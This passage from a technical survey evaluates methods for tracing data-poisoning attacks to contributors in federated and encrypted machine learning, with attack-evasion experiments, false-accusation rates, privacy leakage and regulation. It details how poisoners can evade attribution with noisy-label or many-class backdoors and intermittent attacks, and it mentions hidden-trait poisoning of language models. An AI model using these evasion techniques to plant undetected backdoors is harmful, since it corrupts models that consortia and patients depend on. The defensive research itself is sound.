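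FedRecover also needs the updates from every round, while FLForensics normally saves one round in ten. Using both on CIFAR-10 would take about 150 gigabytes of storage instead of 15. *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) reduces storage by keeping only selected updates, and saves time by restarting from an earlier model that the attackers had not yet affected much. *FedTrident* (2026), a system for classifying road conditions, uses a simpler repair that subtracts the attacker's averaged past updates from the final model. This is only an approximation, because honest clients calculated their later updates from a model that the attacker had already changed.

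## Tests against attackers who adapt to the tracing

Most attackers in the experiments so far did not try to evade tracing. An attacker who expects an audit can look for poison that still causes the error but receives a low responsibility score. The UTrace and FLForensics papers each test such attacks on CIFAR-10.

### Poison that defeats unlearning scores

Rose and colleagues aimed their attacks at unlearning scores, which Camel uses, rather than at their own gradient-similarity scores. Between one and four of the ten data owners were malicious. For both kinds of score, the researchers used models trained without poison to set a threshold intended to flag 0.1% of honest owners. The malicious owners planted a backdoor and changed it in two ways. With noisy labels, the model learned to give the wrong answer with low confidence. With a many-class backdoor, the wrong answer depended on the picture's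 true class. The table gives the share of malicious owners that each method flagged.

| Backdoor | Unlearning, one malicious owner | Gradients, one malicious owner | Unlearning, four | Gradients, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 95% |
| Noisy labels | 22% | 99% | 0% | 95% |
| Many-class | 79% | 100% | 19% | 78% |
| Noisy and many-class | 0.6% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 90% |

The mixture formula predicts the failure on noisy labels, because unlearning can barely raise the loss of a model whose predictions are already close to uniform. Splitting the poison among four owners makes each increase even smaller, and the detection rate falls from 22% to zero.

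The many-class backdoor exploits the formula's failure to account for the damage that unlearning does to a model's ordinary abilities. The attack works only while the model can tell the true classes apart. Unlearning an honest owner's data can weaken that ability and so raise the honest owner's score too, which makes the malicious owners stand out less.

On the many-class backdoor, unlearning still usually ranked the malicious owners near the top, with a mean average precision of 0.97 for one malicious owner and 0.92 for four. Most of the trouble lay in the threshold, and an auditor could still have used the ranking to decide whom to investigate first. With both changes combined, the ranking failed too, so no threshold could have reliably separated the malicious owners from the rest. Mean average precision fell to 0.32 with one malicious owner among the ten and 0.53 with four, while a random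 ordering would average 0.29 and 0.53.

Noise did little harm to the gradient scores, probably because they don't depend on every poisoned image matching the event. The images that kept the target label still matched it in both features and output error, and the top-32 average excludes the others. The weakest gradient result was 78%, for the many-class backdoor with four owners. The threshold was again the problem, since the ranking was perfect. Each owner probably held too few images matching any single event to raise the score clearly above the threshold.

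These tests are strong evidence against relying on unlearning scores alone. They are weaker evidence for gradient scores, because none of the malicious owners tried to reduce their own gradient similarity. Rose and colleagues assume an attacker who fully knows the tracing method, and such an attacker could try this.

The disguise may also weaken the attack. If the model gives the attacker's label a probability of 12% and every other label a little less, an operator who can see the probabilities could send such low-confidence predictions for review. A slightly different picture also might not produce the wrong answer.

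### Clients who attack rarely or weakly

The theorems behind FLForensics apply only if, in every saved round, each attacker's update contributes to the event at least as much as any honest update. A malicious client that trains honestly in some of those rounds violates this condition. Jia and colleagues tested such clients, and others that used less effective triggers. They used the scaling attack with 20 malicious clients out of 100, and the server saved every tenth round. Attack success is the share of triggered images that receive the attacker's label.

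| Attacker's behaviour | Attack success | Malicious clients missed | Honest clients accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack, every round | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| Every second round | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| Every fifth round | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| Every tenth round | 12% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Each round with probability 0.8 | 61% | 5% | 0% |
| Each round with probability 0.5 | 55% | 10% | 1.3% |
| Each round with probability 0.2 | 20% | 35% | 1.3% |
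| Small trigger | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Trigger in varying positions | 10% | 30% | 0% |
| Smallest trigger | 0.1% | 100% | 12.5% |

When the malicious clients attacked every tenth round, FLForensics found all 20 of them but also accused ten honest clients. The honest clients may again have been a label-rich group, which the method mistook for attackers once the real attack had weakened.

When the malicious clients attacked in each round with probability 0.2, the method missed seven of the 20 and accused only one honest client. Chance probably explains some of the misses. Each malicious client would attack in about 30 of the 150 saved rounds and send honest updates in the rest, but some would attack in only 20 and others in 40. Their scores therefore vary, and the lowest are close to those of honest clients.

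The results for fixed schedules are hard to interpret. If a client attacks every second, fifth or tenth round and the server saves every tenth, then either all the saved rounds contain an attack or none do. The perfect results for attacks every second and every fifth round suggest that all of them did. In that case, the server's record looked like that of a constant attacker, and the tests provide little evidence about intermittent attacks in general. The random schedules are a fairer test. A server can depend less on such coincidences by choosing the saved rounds at random and keeping the choice secret.

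### Does evasion cost the attacker success?

Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack weak enough to escape FLForensics achieves little. Li and colleagues give a more general reason to expect this trade-off. They compare training on clean and poisoned data with the same random choices, so any difference in the model's behavior must come from the data. At least one pattern shared by the poisoned examples must change what the model learns enough to produce the attack. The pattern can appear in many examples, have a large average effect in each, or both. An attacker who weakens its effect in each example to make them less conspicuous must therefore put it in more examples.

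The figures support the claim only loosely. Whenever an attack succeeded on more than 20% of triggered images, FLForensics missed at most 10% of the malicious clients. Below that level, an attack's success rate poorly predicted detection. FLForensics found every malicious client when the small trigger succeeded on 14% of images and when a trigger in another corner of the picture succeeded on 16%. But it missed over a third of them in the random attack with probability 0.2, which was more successful than either. Partial evasion can also help an attacker. Clients that attacked with probability 0.5 kept four fifths of the standard attack's success, and two of the 20 went undetected.

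The result for the smallest trigger shouldn't count as evasion, because an attack that almost never causes an error gives an auditor almost nothing to trace. But it does show that FLForensics, given an input on which the attack had essentially failed, accused ten clients, all of them honest.

These results come from one kind of attack on one dataset, with a single audited input per setting. The clients changed how often they attacked or what the trigger looked like, but they didn't design their updates with the two responsibility scores in mind. It is reasonable to hypothesize that stronger attackers would face the same dilemma, but these tests don't establish that.

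A less effective attack can still do harm. The near-zero success of the smallest trigger suggests that a clean model rarely makes this error, so even a 12% success rate is probably a real effect of the poison. Someone who can submit several inputs to a fraud or malware detector needs only one to get through. At a success rate of 20%, five independent attempts would give a 67% chance of at least one success. In medicine, a single error may be enough to harm a patient.

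In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied attacks on individual inputs rather than backdoors. They found that some inputs are much easier to poison than others, and that the two can be distinguished using measurements on a clean model. A low average success rate might therefore hide a few people for whom the attack nearly always works. The researchers suggest that defenders identify the most vulnerable inputs in advance and give them specific protection.

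An audit that misses some attackers can still help. In the test with probability 0.2, expelling the 14 accused clients would leave seven malicious clients out of 86, or about 8%. This might not stop an attack under plain averaging, but it would remove most of the attackers.

### Poison that works through the model's features

The assumption that poisoned data align with the event could fail if the poison acted indirectly, through the network's features. Rose and colleagues leave open whether such an attack is possible, but write that demonstrating one "would have widespread implications".

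The closest test of indirect poison is the clean-label attack that Jia and colleagues traced successfully, in which poisoned cat pictures had internal features like those of dogs. But this poison directly trains the last layer to make the error under investigation, because an image with dog-like features and the label "cat" teaches that layer to call dogs cats. By the last-layer formula, the poison should therefore match the event in both features and output error. FLForensics also scores a client's whole update, including the earlier layers that UTrace leaves out.

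Research on language models has since made indirect poison more plausible. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found that poison with no visible reference to its target survived 11 defences that filter or rewrite training data, but they did not test gradient-based tracing to contributors. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that existing methods for preventing the transfer of hidden traits require knowledge of the trait. An auditor has some of this knowledge, because the misclassification event reveals at least part of the unwanted behaviour. It is still unknown whether the gradients of indirect poison point towards the event.

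In the meantime, an auditor could also record gradients from some earlier layers, which would assign some of the responsibility to the poison in the u × v example. Rose and colleagues found that leaving out the earlier layers usually reduced accuracy only slightly, but their finding covers only attacks that already aligned with the event. Including those layers would take more computation, since the servers would have to backpropagate through more of the network.

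### Inflated credit and hidden blame

Attackers can also manipulate scores that measure how useful a contributor is. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* that a participant can inflate its score while mostly preserving the model's accuracy. In one case, a participant rose from last of ten to second.

Gao and colleagues attacked credit scores, which measure how much a participant improves the model's overall performance and which a consortium might use to divide payments. Their result doesn't show that responsibility scores are equally easy to manipulate. A poisoner who wants less blame needs data that causes the error while appearing not to, whereas a participant who wants more credit has no reason to avoid looking useful.

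The two kinds of score also measure different things, since credit depends on performance across a whole test set and blame depends on one input with one wrong label. A hospital that supplies excellent scans along with a few poisoned ones could deserve high scores for both credit and blame, so a high credit score is no reason to clear a suspect.

Methods for crediting good data and methods for tracing poisoned data can share a weakness if they use the same calculation. For instance, leave-one-out credit compares the model's performance with and without one participant, so two participants with the same good data can both lose credit for it. Similarly, two poisoners can both escape blame under full retraining, because removing one leaves the other's poison in the training data.

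## How often innocent contributors are accused

A false accusation could have legal consequences for an innocent data owner, so Rose and colleagues tried to catch as many malicious owners as possible while keeping the false-positive rate very low. For unlearning scores, the measured false-positive rate was up to 25 times the intended rate.

### Setting a threshold

To set a threshold, Rose and colleagues trained models on different random samples of clean data. They collected ordinary errors that these models made and traced each one as if it were an attack. Every owner was honest, so the results showed how high an honest owner's score can get by chance. They standardised the scores, which usually means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and set the threshold so that 0.1% of the scores exceeded it.

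Setting such a strict threshold requires many clean scores. Tracing 100 errors among ten owners gives 1,000 scores, but only one of them should exceed the threshold, so one or two extreme values would largely determine it. Errors from the same model also tend to resemble one another, so the auditor needs scores from several clean models.

Models trained on clean data, which an auditor could use to calibrate the threshold for an accusation, are hard to get in practice. Nobody can check that the owners' encrypted data are clean, and each extra model requires another slow training run under secure computation. An auditor would probably have to calibrate on similar public data and hope that the threshold also works for the owners' data.

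### Why the threshold fails on poisoned models

The threshold comes from ordinary errors in clean models, but the auditor applies it to attacks on poisoned models, where honest owners' scores may vary more. The table shows the false-positive rates, against a target of 0.1%, for BadNets (the plain backdoor in the earlier tests) on CIFAR-10 with ten owners.

| Malicious owners | Unlearning scores | Gradient-similarity scores |
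|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 1.52% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.71% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.23% | 0% |

Rose and colleagues attribute the high rates of false accusation for unlearning to very small losses. A model with a strong backdoor gives its wrong answer a probability close to one, so the loss on the wrong label is close to zero. When they unlearned honest owners' data, this loss varied by several orders of magnitude.

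Suppose the loss is 0.0001 after unlearning most honest owners, but 0.01 after unlearning one of them. The model still gives the wrong label a probability of 99%, so that owner's data made no practical difference. But the loss is 100 times higher, so the owner stands out on a relative scale. Ordinary errors rarely produce such ratios, because the model is usually less certain. If the loss starts at 0.5, unlearning an honest owner might change it to 0.4 or 0.7.

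An auditor could also require a minimum absolute rise in the loss, say 0.05, before accusing an owner. This would clear the honest owner in the example, but it would also help attackers who use noisy labels, because unlearning one of four such attackers raises the loss by only about 0.04 under the mixture formula.

Gradient scores missed the target less often and by smaller margins. The highest false-positive rate that Rose and colleagues measured for them on images was 0.40%, for a subpopulation attack by two of 20 owners. However, some of the false-positive rates of zero are weak evidence. For a clean-label attack on single images, the published percentages suggest that about 24 events were audited. With one malicious owner among ten, that gives about 216 judgments of honest owners. Even if these judgments were independent, a true false-positive rate of 1.4% would produce no false accusations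 about one time in twenty.

### From rates to accusations

A false-positive rate applies to one honest owner and one event. If p is the rate, n the number of honest owners and m the number of events, and all the judgments are independent, then

chance of at least one false accusation = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × m).

| Situation | Rate per owner | Chance of at least one false accusation |
|---|---|---|
| One event, nine honest owners | 0.1% | 0.9% |
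| One event, nine honest owners | 2.5% | 20% |
| 100 ordinary errors, ten honest owners | 0.1% | 63% |

To reduce the last figure to 5%, the auditor would need a false-accusation rate of about 0.005% per judgment, 20 times stricter. Calibrating a threshold that strict would take tens of thousands of clean scores, and it would miss more malicious owners.

False flags from repeated screening accumulate over rounds, as FLTracer's did. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) describes a screen whose threshold is calibrated once, on development data, with a tail probability of 2%. If each honest client had a 2% chance of being flagged in each round, independently of other rounds, the screen would flag 87% of honest clients at least once in the paper's 100-round tests.

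Real judgments are not independent. Similar errors give an owner similar scores, so an owner who is falsely accused once is likely to be accused again. Suppose the 100 ordinary errors form ten groups of ten, and every error in a group gives the same result. The chance of at least one false accusation falls from 63% to about 10%, but the expected number is still one because a falsely accused owner is accused ten times.

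Dependence therefore makes false accusations rarer but more convincing. Ten accusations against one owner look like ten pieces of evidence, even if they all have the same innocent cause. As in the FedMAST tests, an average rate can also hide differences between contributors. If one owner has a false-positive rate of 1% and the other nine have zero, the average is still 0.1%, but that owner bears the whole 63% risk.

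### Telling attacks from ordinary errors

The proportion of accusations that are false also depends on how many of the traced errors come from attacks. Suppose an auditor traces 1,000 errors among ten owners, and one malicious owner caused ten of them. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% per owner per error, the audits would produce about ten false accusations. Even if they caught the malicious owner all ten times, about half of the accusations would be wrong.

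This problem is worse for FLForensics, which accuses somebody whenever a cluster of clients has a positive average score. It therefore relies on Jia and colleagues' proposed check, which treats the event as an ordinary error if every such cluster has a ratio s′/s between 0.2 and 5. In an ordinary error, clients who push the event towards "bird" probably do so because they push most pictures that way, so their scores for the event and for an unrelated input should be similar. In an attack, the malicious clients push the event much more than the unrelated input.

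In tests, the check correctly identified 96% of attacks and 98% of ordinary errors. If these rates held for 1,000 errors, ten of them caused by attacks, about ten attacks and 20 ordinary errors would be traced. Two thirds of the audits would start from an ordinary error, and each would accuse at least seven clients, the minimum cluster size in FLForensics. The tests included only 50 ordinary errors, of which the check misclassified one. That result is also compatible with a true misclassification rate of 10%, at which about 99 ordinary errors would be traced.

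The check would also have missed the attack in the earlier two-parameter example. The attacker's ratio was exactly 0.2, so the server would have dismissed the attack as an ordinary error. Attackers could raise their ratios further by training on more ordinary bird photographs. The server could also mistake an honest labelling error, such as unripe bananas labelled as cucumbers, for an attack.

### Using several events

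Rose and colleagues suggest that tracing the hardest attacks may require more than one misclassification event. Averaging an owner's scores over several events reduces random variation, so the auditor can lower the threshold without accusing more honest owners.

Suppose honest owners' standardised scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A false-positive rate of 0.1% then requires a threshold of 3.09. If a malicious owner's scores have the same spread but a mean of 2.38, the auditor catches that owner 24% of the time. Rose and colleagues measured about the same rate for gradient scores when four owners shared a subpopulation attack. If the auditor averages each owner's scores over four independent events, the threshold falls to 1.55 at the same false-positive rate, and the auditor catches the malicious owner 95% of the time.

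If the scores for different events have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is only 47%. The auditor must also set the new threshold using groups of events that are as similar to each other as those under investigation. If the auditor sets it as though the events were independent, too many honest owners would be accused, because averaging doesn't remove an innocent cause that all the events share.

The events also need to come from the same attack. The auditor might recognise related events by a visible trigger or the same wrong label, but an attack on a single photograph may produce only one event.

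### Ranking owners for review

An auditor who investigated the top-ranked owner after each of 100 model errors that poisoning did not cause would open 100 investigations into honest owners. Using only the ranking to decide whom to investigate would avoid errors in the threshold, but not these false accusations.

The review would therefore need other evidence, which may be hard to obtain. Rose and colleagues reveal scores only for each owner as a whole, because scores for individual examples could show whether a particular record was in the training data. The reviewer would have to ask the owner for the original data or records of where it came from. Privacy law may have required an honest owner to delete the data after training, and that owner would then have little to offer in its defence.

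### Honest owners with unusual data

The thresholds in these tests come from owners with very similar data. Rose and colleagues divided the images so that each class made up about 10% of an owner's data, with a standard deviation of only three percentage points. In a real consortium, one hospital might supply most of the cases of a disease. That hospital's honest data could score highly whenever the model wrongly predicts that disease, as can happen with label-rich clients in federated learning.

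A modest increase in the spread of honest scores can cause many more false accusations. In the bell-curve example, doubling the standard deviation while keeping the threshold at 3.09 would raise the false-positive rate from 0.1% to about 6%. With nine honest owners, the chance of at least one false accusation per event would rise from 0.9% to 43%. To avoid this, the auditor would need to calibrate on data as uneven as the consortium's and check the false-positive rate for each owner as well as the average.

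### False reports

A dishonest user might report an event to incriminate an owner. Rose and colleagues assume that users who report events are honest, but they mention this risk and suggest cryptographic commitments to protect against it. Jia and colleagues leave deliberately crafted events to future work.

The last-layer formula suggests how such an attack could work. An example gets a high score if its features and output error both match the event's. A user who knows that one hospital has distinctive scans could alter another scan until the model gives it similar features and the same diagnosis. The hospital's honest data would then match the event in both features and output error, and so get a high score.

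The user might not have to fool the model. The score depends on the input and the label the model gave it, but the claim that the label is wrong comes from the user. Someone could submit a correctly diagnosed scan that resembles the hospital's data and say the diagnosis was wrong. The auditor would need independent evidence of the correct answer, which is hard to get if the query is private.

Users who can submit many reports don't need to craft any of them to incriminate an honest owner. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, reporting 1,000 different ordinary errors would have a 63% chance of incriminating a given honest owner at least once, if the judgments were independent. An auditor should therefore record how many events each user has reported, including those that led to no accusation.

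### Source and intent

Even a correct trace shows only that a contributor's data or updates helped cause the error, not that the contributor meant to cause it. Jia and colleagues count genuine clients that an attacker has compromised as malicious, though the owners of those clients may know nothing about the attack.

*Fake or Compromised?* (2024) studies attacks that combine compromised clients with fake ones. In a simulation with 3,400 genuine clients, adding 378 fake clients reduced the model's accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. Using 366 fake clients and 11 compromised ones reduced it by 8.1 points. A perfect audit of the second attack would flag all 377 clients, including 11 genuine participants who were victims.

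Honest participants may also alter their contributions on purpose. *Poison to Detect* (2025) proposes that clients add signals to their training to detect whether the server is overfitting the model to them. A server that uses robust aggregation might mistake these signals for an attack and exclude the clients.

Contributors may be accused of poisoning even when nobody has altered the data. NIST cites research showing that backdoors are indistinguishable from natural features of the data unless the defender makes further assumptions about the attack. Suppose a hospital's scanner prints a small mark on every image, and most of its patients have the same disease. A model could learn to associate the mark with the disease and misdiagnose healthy patients from another hospital with the same type of scanner. An investigator could correctly trace the error to the first hospital's data, then wrongly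 accuse the hospital of poisoning.

The right response depends on what the auditor can show. Evidence that a dataset caused an error may justify leaving it out of the next model, although *FedUP* (2025) notes that wrongly removing an honest client can also harm the model. Punishing the contributor requires evidence of intent, such as messages, access logs or signs that someone deliberately altered the data.

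According to *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, an investigation should establish who acted, what changed, when it changed, and whether others can verify the evidence. Responsibility scores help identify who acted, and scores at individual checkpoints may help establish when the change happened. Neither kind of score shows what a contributor changed, and another auditor can verify the scores only with access to the same training record.

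### Official guidance

Official guidance covers protecting and documenting training data but contains little about accusing contributors. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the NIST taxonomy of attacks, is intended to provide a common language and inform later standards. Its chapter on poisoning recommends access controls, data checks, and ways to verify where a dataset came from and that it hasn't been altered. It describes poison forensics as a way to find the root cause of an attack, but sets no acceptable error rate or standard of proof.

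NIST is still preparing more detailed guidance. Its draft outline for systems that make predictions (NIST, 2026) proposes security controls that include event logging, audit record review, data provenance, and "accountability and traceability". These would help preserve evidence for an investigation, but the outline doesn't specify how strong that evidence must be. NIST planned to complete the series in 2027, and has since renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems. According to the National Law Review, another NIST draft, the Cyber AI Profile, extends supply-chain checks to the origin and integrity of data.

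The EU AI Act of 2024, which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning (Article 15). Article 10 covers the origin of training data, and Article 12 requires systems to be able to log events automatically. The logs are meant to make the system's operation traceable, which is different from tracing an error to a training contributor. None of these articles specifies how certain a provider must be before blaming a contributor.

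A consortium would therefore have to agree on its own standard, preferably in the contract and before training starts. The contract could specify the acceptable false-positive rate, how the auditor must test it, how many events an accusation requires, and how an accused owner can respond.

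## Measurements of tracing when data and updates are hidden

Tracing requires a record of what each contributor did, but privacy protocols are designed to prevent anyone from obtaining one. An auditor can either run the whole trace within the cryptographic protocol, which is slow, or ask contributors to give up some privacy.

### What tracing records reveal

A federated server that stores updates for tracing may be able to rebuild the clients' data from them. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, did this for a simple form of federated learning in which each client sends the gradient of a single batch. An attacker who only observed an honestly trained network recovered 94% to 100% of the images in batches of up to 128. This result doesn't cover the common case in which clients take many local steps before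 sending an update.

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) found a narrower threat from a different kind of attack, which adjusts a guessed input until its gradient matches the client's. All three object detectors it tested resisted the attack when clients trained in the usual mode, and larger, more realistic systems resisted better. Still, a server without tracing can delete each update after averaging it, while the server in the standard FLForensics setting keeps 150 rounds of updates for as long as anyone might want an audit. Those stored updates need about as much protection as the training data.

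Scores for individual examples also leak information about the training data. If an auditor answers each query with the five most influential training examples, someone who submits a training record will often get it back, which confirms that it was in the training set. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019), this attack exposed a quarter of each dataset on average and two thirds of a hospital dataset. Publishing only the scores doesn't fully solve the problem. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (2023) demonstrated an attack that infers from changes in data-value scores whether a record is present, and according to *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026), a distinctive score can mark a record as rare.

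UTrace releases one score per owner, which leaks less information but still leaks some. In the earlier invented example, an honest owner's top-32 average was 0.20. If a user submits a scan that is already in the owner's data, and the model predicts the scan's training label, one of the 32 similarities becomes 1 and the average rises to (1 + 31 × 0.2)/32 = 0.225. Anyone who sees the scores could look for such small rises. Releasing only a list of the accused owners would usually hide them.

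### Running UTrace under encryption

Under secure computation, division and square roots need many more exchanges of messages between the servers than multiplication does. The servers must also perform the same operations whatever the data contain, because a shortcut taken for some examples would reveal something about those examples. Rose and colleagues therefore redesigned three parts of the trace.

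1. **One root per similarity.** Cosine similarity normally takes two square roots and a division. The servers instead multiply the two squared lengths together, take a single reciprocal square root, and multiply it by the inner product. For (3, 4) and (6, 8), the inner product is 50 and the squared lengths are 25 and 100, so the result is 50 × 1/√2,500 = 1.
2. **Sorting that reveals nothing.** To find an owner's 32 highest scores, the servers sort all of them with an algorithm based on secret random shuffles. They never learn which example ended up where, and the number of message rounds doesn't grow with the number of examples.
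3. **A cheap first selection.** The servers first rank an owner's examples by plain inner product, which needs no roots, and compute exact cosines only for the top 512. With about 5,000 images per owner, this avoids nine tenths of the roots.

In the third step, the servers can't fetch the 512 chosen examples by position, because the positions would reveal which examples were chosen. Each row of the sorted table therefore contains the inner products and squared lengths for all 50 checkpoints, and the servers continue with the first 512 rows.

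This selection also brings back the penalty on low-loss examples that cosine similarity was meant to remove, so it may leave out poison that the model has learned thoroughly. Rose and colleagues found that the selection failed to pick out the relevant poison in text, so they computed every cosine similarity for text.

### Costs compared with Camel

The table gives the resources used for CIFAR-10. Honest-but-curious servers follow the protocol but try to learn what they can. Malicious servers may also deviate from it, and guarding against that takes extra work.

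| Task | UTrace | Camel |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation, honest-but-curious servers | 374 hours | 696 hours |
| Preparation, malicious servers | 1,372 hours | 2,734 hours |
| One trace, malicious servers, local network | 187–217 seconds | 27 seconds |
| One trace, malicious servers, long-distance network | 370–374 minutes | 73 minutes |

The preparation times are for a local network. If the timing tests used the same settings as the accuracy tests, both systems go through the training data about 50 times. Camel makes five unlearning passes for each of ten owners, and UTrace makes one pass at each of 50 checkpoints. UTrace's passes take less computation because last-layer gradients need almost no backpropagation. Its preparation time doesn't depend on the number of owners, while Camel's would double with 20 owners.

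Tracing with UTrace probably takes a large fraction of the time needed to train under secure multi-party computation (MPC), although Rose and colleagues describe it as "only a fraction of the MPC training cost". At Camel's rate of about 14 hours per pass, the 30 training passes would take roughly 420 hours with honest-but-curious servers. UTrace's 374 hours would nearly double the total time.

Once an event arrives, Camel traces it faster than UTrace because Camel runs it through one adjusted model per owner, while UTrace runs it through 50 saved models. Those 50 runs take 137 seconds with malicious servers on a local network. The reported overheads suggest that the trace takes about 217 seconds with the single-root method alone and 187 with the first selection added. For data of this size, an auditor could avoid the risk of discarding poisoned data by skipping the selection, which would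 add about 30 seconds to the trace.

Camel's faster tracing hardly matters on a local network. With malicious servers, UTrace needs 1,362 fewer hours of preparation than Camel but takes two to three minutes longer per trace, so Camel would save time overall only after more than 25,000 traces. Distance matters more, because a trace took over six hours in the long-distance tests, where the round-trip delay was 80 milliseconds instead of 0.5. At that speed, tracing 100 events one after another to check for false accusations or combine evidence would take almost 26 days.

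### Proving which data went into training

UTrace works from gradients that the servers saved during training. When an audit reuses the original data instead, a guilty owner could give the auditor a clean dataset in place of the poisoned one. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short value that fixes a dataset without revealing it, so its maker can't later pass off different data as the original.

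Their system, Arc, builds up a receipt as the model is trained and used:

- Before training, each owner commits to its dataset, and the servers check that the data they received match the commitment.
- After training, the servers commit to the model and to the random choices made in training, and sign the full set of commitments. The owners sign it too.
- When a user gets a prediction, the receipt grows to cover the input and the answer.
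- In an audit, everyone supplies their inputs again, and the servers check them against the receipt before computing anything.

An honest user accepts only a valid receipt, so any mismatch found later must come from the party whose input failed the check. Arc also identifies any party that disrupts the audit computation, since owners could otherwise avoid an accusation by making the audit fail. These guarantees hold only if at least one server is honest or, with some of the faster protocols, if a majority are.

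The check is efficient because it avoids recomputing the commitment under encryption. The owner treats its data as the coefficients of a polynomial and commits to that polynomial. For example, the dataset (2, 5, 1) gives g(z) = 2z + 5z² + z³. During the audit, the servers draw a random point, say z = 3, and compute 6 + 45 + 27 = 78 from the shares they hold, which takes only additions and multiplications by known numbers. The owner must then prove that the committed polynomial also equals 78 at that point. If the owner had changed the last entry to 2, the servers would get 105 and the proof would fail. Two different polynomials can agree at only a few points, and in practice the servers draw from so many possible points that the chance of drawing one of these is negligible. A random number added to both sides keeps the value from revealing anything about the data.

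Lycklama and colleagues report that Arc's commitment method is up to 10,000 times faster and up to a million times more compact than earlier ones. For attribution to owners, Arc uses Camel's unlearning approach, so its answers have the same weaknesses as unlearning scores.

A commitment stops a poisoner from swapping in clean data afterwards, but it does not show whether the data are good. A poisoner who commits to poisoned data before training and supplies the same data at the audit passes every check. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), which gives a way to prove that a trainer used the committed data, states that its method does not protect against poisoning.

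The receipt also only partly protects against false reports. It stops a user from inventing a prediction the model never made, but not from reporting a correct prediction as an error.

Arc also needs owners to supply their data again, which an owner can't do if the law required it to delete that data. Extending the commitments to cover UTrace's saved gradients might solve this, but someone would then have to prove that those gradients came from the committed data.

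### FedGT: testing groups of clients

Secure aggregation creates the same conflict in federated learning. In a common version, pairs of clients add random masks that cancel in the total. If one client sends 3 + 50 and another sends 4 − 50, the server receives 53 and −46 but can use only their sum, 7. FLForensics needs each client's own update, so it can't run on this total.

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2025) gives up part of this privacy to identify malicious clients. It is based on group testing, which finds a few infected people by testing pooled samples. The server puts the clients in overlapping groups, sees only the sum of each group's updates, and tests whether the group seems to contain a malicious client.

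Suppose six clients, A to F, form four groups:

| Group | Members |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, D, E |
| 3 | B, D, F |
| 4 | C, E, F |

If only groups 2 and 4 fail, E must be the malicious client, because every other client is in at least one group that passed. With two malicious clients, the pattern can be ambiguous. For example, all four groups fail whether the malicious pair is A and F or B and E.

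The overlap also gives clients less privacy than they would have in separate groups of three. The server can add the sums of groups 1 and 2 and subtract those of groups 3 and 4. B, C, D and E cancel, which leaves twice the difference between A's update and F's, a combination of just two clients. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that the privacy of any such scheme equals that of secure aggregation over r clients, where r is the smallest number of clients left in any combination of the group sums. In this example, r is 2. For their main tests, they chose eight groups of four from 15 clients, arranged so that r is 4.

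FedGT's server measures how well each group's combined model does on 100 validation examples, then clusters the groups by this result and a summary of the model's last layer. Groups in the best cluster pass the test and the rest fail. Because real test results can be wrong, the server assumes a 5% error rate when it estimates how likely each client is to be malicious. It can then follow a cautious rule and accuse only as many clients as it estimates to be malicious, or a stricter one and accuse every client beyond a likelihood threshold.

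In the CIFAR-10 tests, malicious clients labelled horses as deer. With five malicious clients and no defence, the model misclassified nearly 40% of horses as deer. A robust averaging rule that works with secure aggregation, but does not identify malicious clients, cut this to 25%. FedGT tested the groups once, in the fifth round, and cut it to 18% with the cautious rule and 5% with the strict one.

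The accusations were less accurate than this suggests. The published error figure averages the malicious clients missed and the honest clients accused, each as a share of all 15 clients. The cautious rule's 8.8% error therefore means it misjudged 17.6% of the clients, or between two and three of them. Accusing nobody would have produced an error between 8.3% and 10%, depending on whether the average includes runs without attackers. The strict rule's 13.8% error means it misjudged about four clients, most of them probably honest, since it stopped nearly all of the attack.

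Uneven data made this worse for the strict rule. On skin photographs from different imaging systems, where the attackers labelled melanomas as moles, that rule misjudged about six of 15 clients. Both rules still reduced the attack's effect more than removing exactly the malicious clients did, because FedGT also removed honest clients whose unusual data had biased the model. Removing those clients may be worthwhile for the model, but it falsely accuses an honest hospital of poisoning.

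*SMTFL* (2025) also scores clients by group and acknowledges that honest members of a bad group can be flagged. It reshuffles the groups in later rounds to separate honest clients from the culprits.

FedGT has three other limits:

- If every group contains a malicious client, every test fails and the server accuses everyone. With five malicious clients among the 15, the design allows up to a 20% chance of this even when the tests are perfect.
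- The work of finding the culprits grows exponentially with the number of groups, so Xhemrishi and colleagues restrict FedGT to federations of fewer than 50 clients.
- The tests look for poor performance on clean validation examples. A backdoor that leaves ordinary performance intact would probably pass.

Tracing a misclassification back to groups of clients might solve the backdoor problem. The basic federated score is an inner product with the client's update, so the score of a group's summed update is the sum of its members' scores. A server that saved each group's summed update could calculate which groups pushed the model towards the error, then look for the clients those groups share. It couldn't rescale each client's update first, as FLForensics does in its experiments, and an honest client with a strongly negative score could hide an attacker in the same group. Neither paper tests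 this combination.

### VeilFL: anonymous members with repeated faults

Some consortia want to hide even who took part in a round. Members can prove they are registered without revealing which member they are, but then the server can't tell whether ten bad submissions came from ten careless members or one persistent attacker. *VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) first links faults by the same member and reveals the member's name only later.

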